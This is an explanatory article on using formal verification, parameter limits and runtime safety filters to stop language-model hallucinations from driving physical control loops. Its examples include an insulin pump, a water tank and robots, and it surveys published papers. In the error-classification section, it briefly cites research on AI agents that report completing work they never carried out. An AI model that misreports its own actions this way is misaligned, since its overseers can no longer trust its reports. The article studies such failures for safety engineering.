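# Can formal verification keep a language model's hallucinated actions out of a safety-critical control loop?

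## A language model in a control loop, and what a hallucinated action is

A feedback controller measures a physical process, compares the measurement with a target, and acts to close the gap. A thermostat does this for a room, an automated insulin pump does it for a person with type 1 diabetes, and a chemical plant runs many such loops. In the past few years, researchers have begun to put large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, into these loops. The model reads the measurements as text and proposes a command. This approach is attractive because the model can take in almost any kind of information and explain its commands in ordinary language that a doctor or plant operator can follow. But language models sometimes produce fluent, confident output that is false, which researchers call hallucination, and in a control loop that output acts on the physical process.

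Engineers therefore place a safety check between the model and the machine, and some describe the check as formally verified. How much protection it provides depends on where it sits, what it tests, and which kind of error is the concern.

### One trip around the loop

Control engineers call the thing under control the plant, whether it is a reactor, a robot arm or a patient's glucose metabolism. A sensor measures the plant, the controller turns the measurement into a command, and an actuator (a valve, a motor, a pump) carries the command out. Disturbances also change the plant's state, as when a meal raises glucose or a cold feed chills a reactor. The sensor then takes a new reading and the cycle repeats. This repetition lets the controller correct small errors, including its own, but it also means that a bad command changes the state from which the next command has to start.

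An insulin controller called LLM-T1D, which Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, tried out on simulated patients, shows what changes when a language model joins in. The system works in five-minute steps. At each step an ordinary program writes the last hour of glucose readings, insulin deliveries and announced meals into a structured text: glucose 195 mg/dL, rising rapidly, 2.5 units of insulin on board (the estimated amount of earlier insulin still acting in the body). The model reads this and generates a dose together with a reason. A parser extracts the number. A safety filter, the component between model and actuator, compares the number with limits for that patient and either passes it, cuts it down or sets it to zero. The pump delivers whatever is left. In symbols, with $s$ for the measured state,

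$$x = T(s), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x), \qquad \hat{a} = D(y), \qquad u = S(\hat{a}, s),$$

where $x$ is the text, $y$ the model's reply, $\hat{a}$ the dose in that reply and $u$ the dose the pump delivers. The wavy sign matters. The model samples its reply from a probability distribution, so the same text can produce a different dose on another occasion. The functions $T$, $D$ and $S$ are conventional code that gives the same answer every time. The reason is there for people to read, and Sarkar explicitly declines to treat it as evidence that the dose is safe.

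In LLM-T1D the model picks the dose itself. Most published systems instead put the model in a supervisory layer that adjusts the targets of a faster controller below it. A supervisory model might set a reactor's target temperature every few minutes while a conventional controller moves the steam valve many times a second. Du and Chan (2026) give the reasons in their survey, *Large Language Models in the Loop*: a model replies too slowly for a fast loop, its replies vary from one call to the next, and nobody has a stability proof for it, whereas engineers often have one for the controller underneath. They also list robot systems in which the model issues the motor actions itself, and they rate the guarantees there as the weakest. In their view a language model is rarely suitable as a direct controller, and only on slow plants that can tolerate the delay. An insulin pump that decides every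 five minutes is a plausible candidate.

The supervisory arrangement protects the inner loop from the model's slowness, but it protects less well against the model's mistakes, because a conventional controller tracks a wrong target as closely as a right one.

### Proof, check and test

People use the word "verified" for at least three different activities, which can be distinguished with a toy example. A language model controls the inlet of a water tank 100 cm deep. Once a minute, it decides whether to open the inlet, and an open inlet raises the level by at most 2 cm a minute. The level gauge is accurate to within 1 cm. The specification, the exact statement of what the system must always or never do, is that the tank never overflows.

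Testing means running the system and watching what happens. An engineer might simulate a thousand days and see no overflow. That result is evidence about other days to the extent that they resemble the simulated ones.

A runtime check examines every command during operation. Here it could be a single rule that keeps the inlet shut whenever the gauge reads above 95 cm, whatever the model proposes. An engineer can write such a rule on a hunch and get it wrong. A plausible cut-off of 98 cm, for example, would be too high, because when the gauge reads 98 the true level may be 99, and a minute of filling would raise it to 101.

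Formal verification is a mathematical proof that every behaviour of a modelled system satisfies the specification. The proof for the 95 cm rule is short. Suppose the level is at or below 98 cm. If the gauge reads 95 cm or less, the true level is at most 96 cm, and one minute of filling brings it to at most 98 cm. If the gauge reads more than 95 cm, the inlet stays shut and the level does not rise. Either way, the level is at or below 98 cm at the next reading, so the same argument applies to every later reading.

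This proof does not involve the language model, so the result holds whether the model is excellent or answers at random. That is most of the appeal of checking commands. Xu, Liu and Kong (2026), who present *SafePilot*, a framework for language models that plan for physical systems, call checking the model itself practically infeasible because it has so many parameters. They add that traditional verification tools cannot judge inputs and outputs in natural language.

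The proof depends on the 2 cm and 1 cm figures. If a second pipe starts feeding the tank, the theorem still holds for the tank it describes, but the real tank overflows. The proof also covers only overflow, so the model can let the tank run dry even though every command passes the check.

### What counts as a hallucinated action

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to its source, to its current loose use for nearly any confident falsehood. The paper's own definition requires a reference world that determines what is true, such as a document, database or simulator, and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output is a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false in that world. Claims that the reference world leaves open count as unknown.

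This definition fits the model's reasons better than its commands. Readings can show that "Glucose is falling" is false, but "Deliver 2 units" is neither true nor false. If the model chose a bad dose despite a correct understanding of the patient's condition, Liu and colleagues would attribute the error to planning, which they distinguish from hallucination.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a test of language models that operate software, gives a definition closer to what a controller needs. It counts an action as hallucinated when the action is unfaithful to the task instructions, to the history of earlier steps, or to what the system currently observes. In one case, a model had to send two people messages about their passwords. Its click to switch from Mike's chat to Mark's failed, but the model didn't account for the screen still showing Mike's chat and sent Mark's password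 to Mike. By this definition, hallucinated actions are only some of the wrong actions a model can take. Many of the others come from ignorance of the domain or flawed planning.

Hallucinated actions can also be defined by their outcome. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) labels an action hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time remaining to complete the task, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. That makes sense for recovering from a cyberattack, which eventually ends, but it doesn't suit glucose control, which is ongoing and where the right command is often to do nothing.

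For a control loop, it is useful to define a hallucinated action as a command that the model proposes with apparent confidence but that the actual state of the plant or the task does not warrant. This definition is broader than Zhang and colleagues' because it includes bad planning as well as misperception, and even a command from a model that has correctly read a broken sensor. The breadth is useful because the cause of a bad command makes no difference to the patient, and a safety filter typically receives a number and some measurements, from which it cannot tell whether the number came from an invented meal or from poor arithmetic.

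Errors in such a loop fall into seven classes, which differ a great deal in how easily a filter can catch them.

1. The command is malformed or unavailable. The reply contains no number, or two, or it arrives too late to use.
2. The command lies outside fixed limits, such as 40 units from a pump with a ceiling of 10.
3. The command lies within the limits but is dangerous in the present state. Three units may be routine before dinner and hazardous when glucose is 85 mg/dL and falling.
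4. The command is safe in itself but wrong for the situation. Needless action belongs here, and so does failure to act, as when the model orders no extra insulin after a large meal.
5. A sequence of individually admissible actions does harm. (An admissible action is one that the filter lets through.) Insulin acts for hours, so a run of small doses, each acceptable alone, can add up to an overdose.
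6. The command rests on false or invented input: a faulty reading, a meal nobody ate, a valve that the model takes to be open because it ordered it open.
7. The explanation is false, whatever the merits of the command. The dose may be right while the reason cites a trend that the readings do not show.

Classes 1 to 5 describe the command as the filter receives it, class 6 describes the command's origin, and class 7 describes the text that accompanies it, so one event can belong to several classes. For example, an invented meal (class 6) may lead to a dose that is dangerous now (class 3) or to one that happens to do no harm. Class 1 is not strictly a hallucinated action, because it contains no usable command, but every loop must handle it.

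Research on robots and software agents has documented class 6 fairly well. *HEAL* (2025), a study of language models that direct robots, introduces mismatches between the task description and the scene, and traces the resulting hallucinations to a failure to ground the instructions in what the robot observes. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes agents that report completing a stage of the work they never carried out. Such a report belongs to class 7 because it misstates the model's own actions, and the error also falls into class 6 once the next command builds on it.

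### Will better models stop hallucinating?

The best-known statistical argument for expecting hallucination comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Its core is a reduction. Anyone with a language model can use it as a classifier, by calling an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Producing valid answers is therefore at least roughly as hard as recognising them, and where recognition fails, generation must fail as well. The theorem reads

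$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta .$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often it misjudges whether a statement is valid, over an even mix of valid statements and random errors. $|V|$ and $|E|$ count the valid and the erroneous statements among all plausible ones, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities depart from the true frequencies. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, pushes $\delta$ towards zero. A person's birthday has 364 wrong dates to one right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is small too. That leaves the classification error, which is necessarily large for facts that follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least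 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

The result has acknowledged limits. Kalai and Vempala (2023) noted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the argument, that it gives no statistical reason for errors on facts that recur in the training data or on systematic tasks such as arithmetic. The result also concerns base models, before the further training that turns them into assistants. A system that looks answers up in a fixed database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates.

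Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models still hallucinate because of how they are scored. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, which makes answering worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right exceeds $t$. In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of the time and stated the penalty in the question. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below the zero that a system would get by declining every question.

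They also tested the model without any stated penalty, having it answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's share of correct answers fell from 49 to 42 per cent, and its share of wrong answers, calculated from the published scores, fell from 44 to 14 per cent. Training can produce a similar trade-off. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers substantially without severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

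Other theorists hold that hallucination is inevitable for any model. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the theorem behind this view, from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024): for every computable language model, there is a computable function, representing the truth, that the model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. However, *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), itself an impossibility paper, cites work showing that hallucinations become statistically negligible with enough good training data.

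The camps disagree less in their mathematics than their titles suggest. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, distinguishes a system that must always answer from one that may abstain. By classical undecidability results, a system that must answer every yes-or-no question in a rich enough formal domain will get some wrong. A system that may abstain can avoid all errors by always abstaining, so the interesting quantity is coverage, the set of questions on which the system guarantees a correct answer. Imamura shows that coverage has a limit. For a sufficiently strong formal theory, no computable system can say yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. This limit does not apply in decidable domains, such as arithmetic with addition alone. Imamura also notes that these results do not give an error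 rate for a deployed model.

These theorems aren't about control, either. A proof that a model fails on some function doesn't show that it fails on insulin dosing. The birthday bound also fits poorly, because the patient's current glucose is in the prompt and the model doesn't need to remember it. Two other causes that Kalai and colleagues list look more relevant. The first is that the model is poor at the task, and progress does help with this. DeepSeek-V3 could not count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten attempts, but the related model R1, which reasons step by step, could. The second is input unlike the training data. This is harder to fix, because a plant tends to enter unfamiliar states when something has gone wrong.

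Abstaining also has more serious consequences in a control loop than in a quiz, because the plant keeps changing while the model gives no answer, and leaving a valve where it is is still a decision. Each "I don't know" becomes a class 1 event for the fallback controller, the simple, trusted controller that takes over when a command is missing or the filter rejects it. If the fallback is too conservative for the situation, the result is a class 4 failure to act. It is reasonable to expect hallucination rates to fall, but no current theory supports expecting a rate of zero on a plant that must always have some command.

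### Three claims

Sarkar promises "strict formal safety verification against hallucinations" in the abstract. The main mechanism for this is a set of hard limits on the dose. Wording like this can mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the actuator never carries out a dangerous command. It is about the filter's output, and it covers classes 2, 3 and 5, plus class 1 if the fallback is safe. The 95 cm rule establishes it for the tank, but only for overflow. "Dangerous" means whatever the specification forbids, so a pump that refuses every dose satisfies a specification that forbids only low glucose.

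A stronger claim is that the actuator never carries out a wrong command. This claim also covers class 4, so proving it requires a specification of the right action in every state. Anyone who could write that specification in full would already have most of a controller, and the language model would have little left to do.

The third claim, that the model does not hallucinate, is about the model's output, including the invented inputs of class 6 and the false explanations of class 7. Filtering commands does not affect whether this claim is true. The 95 cm rule prevents a model from flooding the tank even if the model makes up every gauge reading it cites. But if the gauge is stuck at 60 cm, a model that reports the reading correctly can still fill the tank until it overflows, because the rule relies on the same gauge.

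## What can be proved: the network, the policy it follows, or the code it writes

The water tank proof does not cover the language model. Researchers have also looked for properties they could prove about the model itself, or about a part of the system that makes more of the decisions than a filter does.

### The network's weights

A neural network is a long formula. Each node multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights, adds them up, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. In many networks that function is the ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, which turns negative numbers into zero. Because the weights are available, an engineer can ask precisely whether any input in a given region produces an output that breaks a given rule. A program called a verifier searches for such an input, called a counterexample. If the verifier proves that none exists, the rule holds for every input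 in the region, tested or not.

The ReLUs make verification hard. Each is either on or off, and once the verifier fixes every node's state, the network becomes linear and routine to check. But $n$ nodes have up to $2^n$ combinations of states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Its algorithm avoids most of the combinations. It starts from a trial solution that may violate some of the ReLU constraints, repairs it step by step, and splits a node into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing. Splitting about 10 per cent of the nodes was often enough to leave the rest with only one possible state.

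Katz and colleagues tried this on 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each has 300 ReLU nodes and takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. For all 42 networks they tested on this point, they proved that the output is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Checking a rule about distant, slower aircraft took almost 110 hours of computing for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. On one network, they found an input where its advice differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace. Even the successful proofs have a small gap, because Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, which Katz and colleagues concede does not guarantee a correct result.

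A rule of this kind covers one decision, not what happens to the aircraft afterwards. *Verisig* (Ivanov and Weimer, 2018) verifies the whole loop. It uses networks built from another function, the sigmoid $\sigma$, which satisfies the differential equation $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$. Engineers describe plants with differential equations too, so the network and the plant can be merged into a single system. Existing tools then compute its reachable set, all the states the plant could enter within a given time. If that set contains no unsafe state, the loop is safe for that period.

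Researchers are still developing tools to verify neural networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 16 regular benchmarks. But Du and Chan conclude that exact verifiers such as Reluplex and Verisig do not scale to language models. One reason is that verifying a network of 300 nodes could take hours, and a language model has billions of weights. Another is that a language model's layers multiply values together, so they do not become linear when the verifier fixes a few units as on or off.

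Faster computers would not remove the other obstacle, which is that the model's input and output are text. For the drone, "the other aircraft is close and ahead" translates into a range for each of five numbers. There is no comparable way to write down the set of all texts that mean "glucose is low and falling", or the set of acceptable replies, so the verifier has no exact statement to prove.

### The policy on a small finite problem

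Text input is less of an obstacle when a program writes the prompts. Suppose the prompt for the water tank is a fixed sentence that contains the gauge reading in whole centimetres. Then there are only 101 possible prompts, and an engineer can run the model on each one and record its answer. The network is still opaque, but its policy, the rule that assigns an action to each state, is now a table with 101 rows.

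Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, automate this for tasks that involve chance. The user describes the task as a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions, and the probability of each next state after each action. From the starting state, the tool writes a prompt, queries the language model, extracts an action from the reply, and adds every state that action could lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. Each of these states now has a fixed action, so only chance determines what happens next, and the result is a Markov chain. A standard program called a model checker then calculates the exact probability that the chain ever reaches a bad state.

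Gross and colleagues checked five small open models on three toy tasks, along with policies they trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). In the first task, a taxi has to reach a petrol station before its fuel runs out. In the second, an agent crosses a frozen lake, a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice, where it moves as intended only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. In the third, a trader buys and sells shares and must not lose everything. The table gives the probability of failure.

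| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result within 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Apart from rounding, these figures are exact for the modelled task, whereas a finite number of simulated runs could give only estimates. Mistral's zero on the lake comes from a Markov chain with only four states and ten transitions. A model that answers "up" in every cell would produce exactly that chain. The agent would push against the top edge and slide back and forth along the top row, which has no holes, so it would never fall in, but it would also never reach the goal in the opposite corner. This is a class 4 error, a safe command that is wrong for the situation,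 with a perfect safety score. The user could detect it with the same tool by also computing the probability of reaching the goal.

DeepSeek's zero for the taxi has a different weakness. The chain has only six states, and two of the model's replies contained no valid action. The parser substituted a default action for those replies, so the result reflects the model, the parser and the default action together.

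The method requires deterministic decoding and a fixed prompt. A language model normally samples its replies, so a single query would not establish what it does in a given state. Gross and colleagues fix the random seed so the same prompt always produces the same reply. To verify a model that samples freely, they would need the probability of every possible action, which the software they used to run the models did not provide. The prompt must stay fixed because rewording it may change the model's actions, and so the policy being verified. The proof therefore covers one set of weights with one prompt and one seed, and it no longer applies when the supplier updates the model.

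The method also needs a small number of states, which few real plants have. Sarkar's insulin controller reads twelve glucose values at each step. If each can be any whole number from 40 to 400, there are about $5 \times 10^{30}$ combinations, before counting insulin and meals. Not all of them are reachable, but the largest chain that Gross and colleagues completed had only 691 states and took 11 minutes, most of it spent waiting for the model. DeepSeek, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of the lake.

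The failure rates in the table provide little evidence about today's leading models, which are far larger, but the number of states grows the same way for any model. To reduce the number of states, an engineer can group glucose values into a few coarse bands, but then has to show that the grouping loses no important information.

### A small verifiable network beside the large one

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, keep the task realistic and shrink the network that needs verifying. Their design, FEARL, splits a robot's policy into two parts. A large model reads the camera image and the instruction and condenses them into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. Only a small network, with two layers of 32 units, chooses the action, using this list and readings from safety sensors, such as laser distances.

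The property they set out to prove concerns the small network only:

$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(s, z) \notin A_{\text{unsafe}} \qquad \text{for every } z \in [-1, 1]^d .$$

Here $s$ stands for the safety readings, $R$ for a region of those readings, $z$ for the $d$ numbers from the large model, and $\pi(s,z)$ for the chosen action. One rule for an indoor robot forbids driving forward when the laser distances straight ahead are 20 cm or less. If the large model mistakes a wall for a doorway, $z$ changes, but the proof still holds because it covers every value $z$ can take. The reasoning is the same as for the tank, except that a trained network replaces the handwritten rule.

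In practice the verifier certifies only some regions of the input space. In the rest, a safety filter checks each action while the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones. The certificate is also statistical. It gives 99.99 per cent confidence that unsafe choices make up at most 0.5 per cent of the certified volume. This is weaker than formal verification as defined for the tank, which allows no exceptions. The robot may still make unsafe choices more than 0.5 per cent of the time if it keeps returning to a part of the space where they occur. Corsi and colleagues account for this by multiplying the 0.5 per cent bound by a term for how concentrated the robot's visits are.

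They tested the design on three simulated tasks, one with two large models. The second model, SmolVLA, is off-the-shelf and turns images and instructions into robot actions. Each pair of figures gives results without the filter, then with it.

| Task | Certified volume | Success without / with filter | Violations without / with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 99.4% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
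| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% / 0% |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 0% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% / 0% |

Verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes and is needed only once, before the robot starts. The violations disappeared in every task, although the small network alone had not eliminated them. The effect on the success rate varied. With SmolVLA, it fell by 12 points, even though the filter replaced barely 1 per cent of the actions.

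Corsi and colleagues also ran a physical robot in a small room, 18 times with the filter and 18 times without it. The robot reached its goal in 61.1 per cent of runs either way. It collided in 27.8 per cent of runs without the filter and in none with it. The difference is encouraging, but 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. When a laser beam returned no valid reading, the software recorded the maximum range of 3 metres, so a beam lost on a shiny surface counts as open floor. The certificate holds for the numbers the network receives, even when they don't match the room.

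The design suits rules that can be written in terms of a few sensor readings. Corsi and colleagues give the counterexample of a rule that a robot should not put a glass cup near the edge of a table, since distance sensors cannot identify an object as a glass cup. In an insulin controller, rules about glucose and insulin on board would fit easily, but a rule that depends on whether the patient has really eaten the meal they announced would not.

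### Taking the model out of the loop

If the model finishes its work before the plant starts, it cannot send a hallucinated command during operation. It writes a program or a formal description of the problem, conventional software checks or solves it, and only the finished result goes to the plant. Du and Chan rate this arrangement's guarantees as the strongest of any they survey, because engineers can apply all their usual tools to the finished result. Their examples include models that write code for industrial controllers and models that translate planning problems into formal notation for a classical planner to solve.

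The tank example shows how verifying generated code works. Suppose the model writes a program with a cut-off of 98 cm, which is too high. A verifier that has the specification and the figures for the tank returns a counterexample in which the tank overflows. The model lowers the cut-off to 95 cm, and the verifier proves that the program meets the specification. The first mistake caused a delay but no overflow, because the unverified program never went into service.

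Du and Chan note that such exchanges often fail to produce a valid plan within the permitted number of attempts. Verifiers also reject some correct programs because they cannot find a proof. A verifier cannot use a request in ordinary language, such as "don't let the tank overflow", until someone translates it into a formal statement. If a model does the translation, the person who made the request needs some way to confirm that the statement means what they meant, such as a formal notation that reads almost like English.

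Software can also construct a controller that is correct from the start, instead of checking a finished one. *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025) does this for a vehicle that must reach a target without touching obstacles. A program divides the vehicle's possible positions and headings into grid cells. For each cell and each steering command, it finds every cell the vehicle might end up in. It then searches this finite map for a set of commands that always reaches the target and never hits an obstacle. The map includes every possible outcome, and some impossible ones, so a solution on the grid also works for the continuous model of the vehicle.

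The language model only reads the task description and extracts the numbers for the boundaries, start, target and obstacle corners. A second language model compares these numbers with the description and returns any mismatch for correction.

According to the published abstract, this raised the success rate from 20 per cent, when a language model planned the route directly, to 80 per cent. Bayat and colleagues had 20 problems, each in three wordings, and these percentages count a problem as solved if at least one wording worked. When each wording is counted separately, correct results rose from 7 to 39 out of 60, or from 12 to 65 per cent. The system solved all three wordings for only 10 of the 20 problems. A user normally describes a task once, so 65 per cent is closer to what that user would experience.

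The checking model stopped most of the faulty results, but a few got through. Although the abstract describes maintaining safety guarantees through automated validation, the method lacks formal guarantees, as noted in the paper's conclusion. The checker is a language model and has the usual weaknesses of one. The team limited the exchange to two rounds because in longer ones the first model sometimes produced wrong code that looked valid enough to pass. The mathematics of the grid does not protect against such errors. If the model places a warehouse shelf a metre too far to the left, the resulting controller is guaranteed to avoid the shelf's modelled position, but not its real one.

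A follow-up, *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026), replaces the second model with a person. A language model translates the request into temporal logic, a formal language for properties over time. A program with fixed grammatical rules then turns the formula back into English, and the user confirms or rejects it. Among the requests that the model had translated correctly and the software could handle, 97 per cent yielded a controller, and every one of those controllers met its specification. However, the best model translated only 48 per cent of the robot-navigation requests correctly.

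Moving the model out of the loop can also make mistakes last longer. A model in the loop that picks a bad dose can choose a different one five minutes later, but a wrong number in a problem statement stays in force until somebody notices it. The plant also loses the flexibility that made a language model attractive, since nothing left in the loop can interpret an unforeseen situation.

### If the model's error had a bound

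Control theory offers an argument that would leave the model in the loop without verifying it at all. Du and Chan build their survey around it. They treat the model as a supervisor that sets a parameter $\theta$, such as a target temperature, for a conventional controller, and they split this parameter into the ideal value and an error:

$$\theta = \theta^* + \delta .$$

They assume that a small error in $\theta$ causes only a proportionally small error in the controller's command. The argument then needs two premises. The first is that the loop tolerates disturbances, in the sense that

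$$\|x(t)\| \;\leq\; \beta(\|x(0)\|, t) + \gamma\big(\sup \|d\|\big),$$

where $x$ is the deviation from the target and $d$ the disturbance, which here comes from the model's error. The term $\beta$ fades to zero with time, and $\gamma$ grows with the largest disturbance. Engineers call this property input-to-state stability. The second premise is that the model's error has a bound. If both hold, the plant settles near its target, and how near depends on the bound and on the time between calls to the model.

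A reactor that moves halfway to its set temperature at each step makes this concrete. If the ideal temperature is constant and the model's error is $\delta_k$ at step $k$, the deviation follows

$$x_{k+1} = \tfrac{1}{2} x_k + \tfrac{1}{2} \delta_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |x_k| \;\leq\; \frac{|x_0|}{2^k} + \max |\delta| .$$

A reactor that starts 10 degrees from the ideal ends up within about 2 degrees of it if the model never errs by more than 2 degrees.

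Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, because each system has to establish the premises for itself. Engineers can often prove the first premise for a conventional controller using established theory. The same theory also covers a model that replies late, which amounts to a delay, or not at all, which leaves the old target in force. A hallucination is harder to handle because the loop receives a definite value and acts on it.

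Nobody has established the second premise for a language model. Du and Chan write it as a limit on the probability that the error exceeds a given size, and they call finding such a limit the most important open theoretical problem in the field. A model can be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so its probabilities do not show how large its error is. The most direct approach is conformal prediction, which uses past cases to decide when a model is so uncertain that it should defer. It gives statistical guarantees for some planners, but not the uniform bound that the stability argument requires.

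Even a known probability would leave considerable risk. An insulin controller makes 288 decisions a day, so if one in a thousand exceeds the limit, it will happen about once every three and a half days. In the reactor, a single error of 40 degrees moves the temperature by 20 degrees in one step. The deviation then fades, as the theory predicts, but too late if a 15-degree deviation is dangerous. When the parameter is a mode, such as heating or cooling, an error can't be small, and the assumption of a proportionally small effect fails.

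A simple way to make the second premise true is to limit the value after the model produces it. If ordinary code confines the target to between 70 and 80 degrees, and the ideal lies in that range, the error cannot exceed 10 degrees, whatever the model writes. The bound comes from the limits rather than the model, so a wider range allows a larger error.

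## Checking one command before it reaches the actuator

A limit on the size of a command bounds the model's error, but a command within the limit can still be dangerous. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on safety filters, describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car still meets the requirement not to hit the wall, but it can no longer stop in time. An action that breaks no limit now can lead to a state in which failure is unavoidable, which Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, call the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. A useful filter therefore has to test whether the plant can still be kept safe after the command.

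### A proof that does not involve the model

The test relies on an invariant set, a set of states that a controller can always keep the plant inside once it is there. Suppose the plant follows

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the command that the actuator receives, and $w_k$ a disturbance from a set $W$ that the engineer has decided to allow for. Let $S$ be a set of states, none of them dangerous. For each state $x$ in $S$, the safe commands are those that keep the plant in $S$ under every one of these disturbances:

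$$K(x) = \{\, u : f(x, u, w) \in S \ \text{ for every } w \in W \,\}.$$

$S$ is invariant if $K(x)$ contains at least one command for every $x$ in $S$. The filter passes the model's proposal if it belongs to $K(x)$ and otherwise sends a command that does.

A plant that starts in $S$ stays in $S$, whatever the model proposes. To prove this, suppose the plant is in $S$ at step $k$. Then $K(x_k)$ is not empty, so the filter has a command to send. By the definition of $K$, that command leads to a state in $S$ for every disturbance in $W$, so the plant is still in $S$ at step $k+1$. Since the plant starts in $S$, it is in $S$ at every later step by induction.

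For the water tank, $S$ contains all levels up to 98 cm. $K(x)$ contains both "open" and "shut" up to 96 cm, and only "shut" above that. Allowing for the 1 cm gauge error lowers the cut-off to 95 cm.

The model's proposal affects only which member of $K(x)$ the actuator receives. The proof therefore still holds for a new version of the model, unlike the proofs of Gross and colleagues. Hobbs and colleagues add that verification gets no harder as the untrusted controller grows more complex. That controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

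The proof needs seven premises:

1. The plant starts in $S$.
2. Every state in $S$ really is safe.
3. The function $f$ describes the real plant, and the real disturbances stay within $W$.
4. The filter works from the true state or allows for the full measurement error.
5. The filter finds a member of $K(x)$ before the actuator needs a command.
6. The actuator carries out that command and accepts commands from no other source.
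7. Nothing dangerous happens between one check and the next.

If any of these premises is false, the guarantee no longer holds, as happened with the tank that had a second pipe. An incorrect sensor reading, for example, makes the fourth premise false.

Engineers have some freedom in choosing $S$. The largest invariant set within the permitted states, which Hobbs and colleagues call the viability kernel, allows the model the widest range of commands, but it can be hard to compute. A smaller invariant set is just as safe, but it makes the filter reject more good commands.

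### From a parser to a forecast

The table lists the common filters from weakest to strongest, using the error classes from the first section.

| Filter | What a proof can establish | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted vocabulary and parser | Every command is well formed | Class 1 |
| Fixed limits | Every command is within its range | Class 2 |
| State-dependent lockout | The rule always applies; the plant is safe only if the rule also keeps it in an invariant set | Class 3, where an engineer foresaw the danger |
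| Shadow simulation | Little, unless the plant has only one possible future | Class 3, where the forecast is right |
| Reachable set | The plant stays safe under every disturbance in $W$ | Class 3, and class 5 if every plan ends in a safe state |
| Control barrier function | The same | Classes 3 and 5 |

None of these filters catches a safe command that is wrong for the situation (class 4). They catch a command based on an invented input (class 6) only if the command is dangerous and the filter has its own correct measurements. A false explanation (class 7) always passes because the filters don't read explanations.

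A restricted vocabulary limits the model to a fixed set of commands, and a parser rejects anything else. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) describes such an interface for a simulated four-legged robot that takes orders in English. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, translates each order into 17 bits that set the gait, which feet touch the ground, a speed from 0 to 15, and whether to turn, crouch or jump. Conventional code then ensures that every field holds a valid value. Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 160 simulations with odd orders such as "Show us how nervous you are". Every command was well formed, but without a further filter the robot behaved unsafely 123 times.

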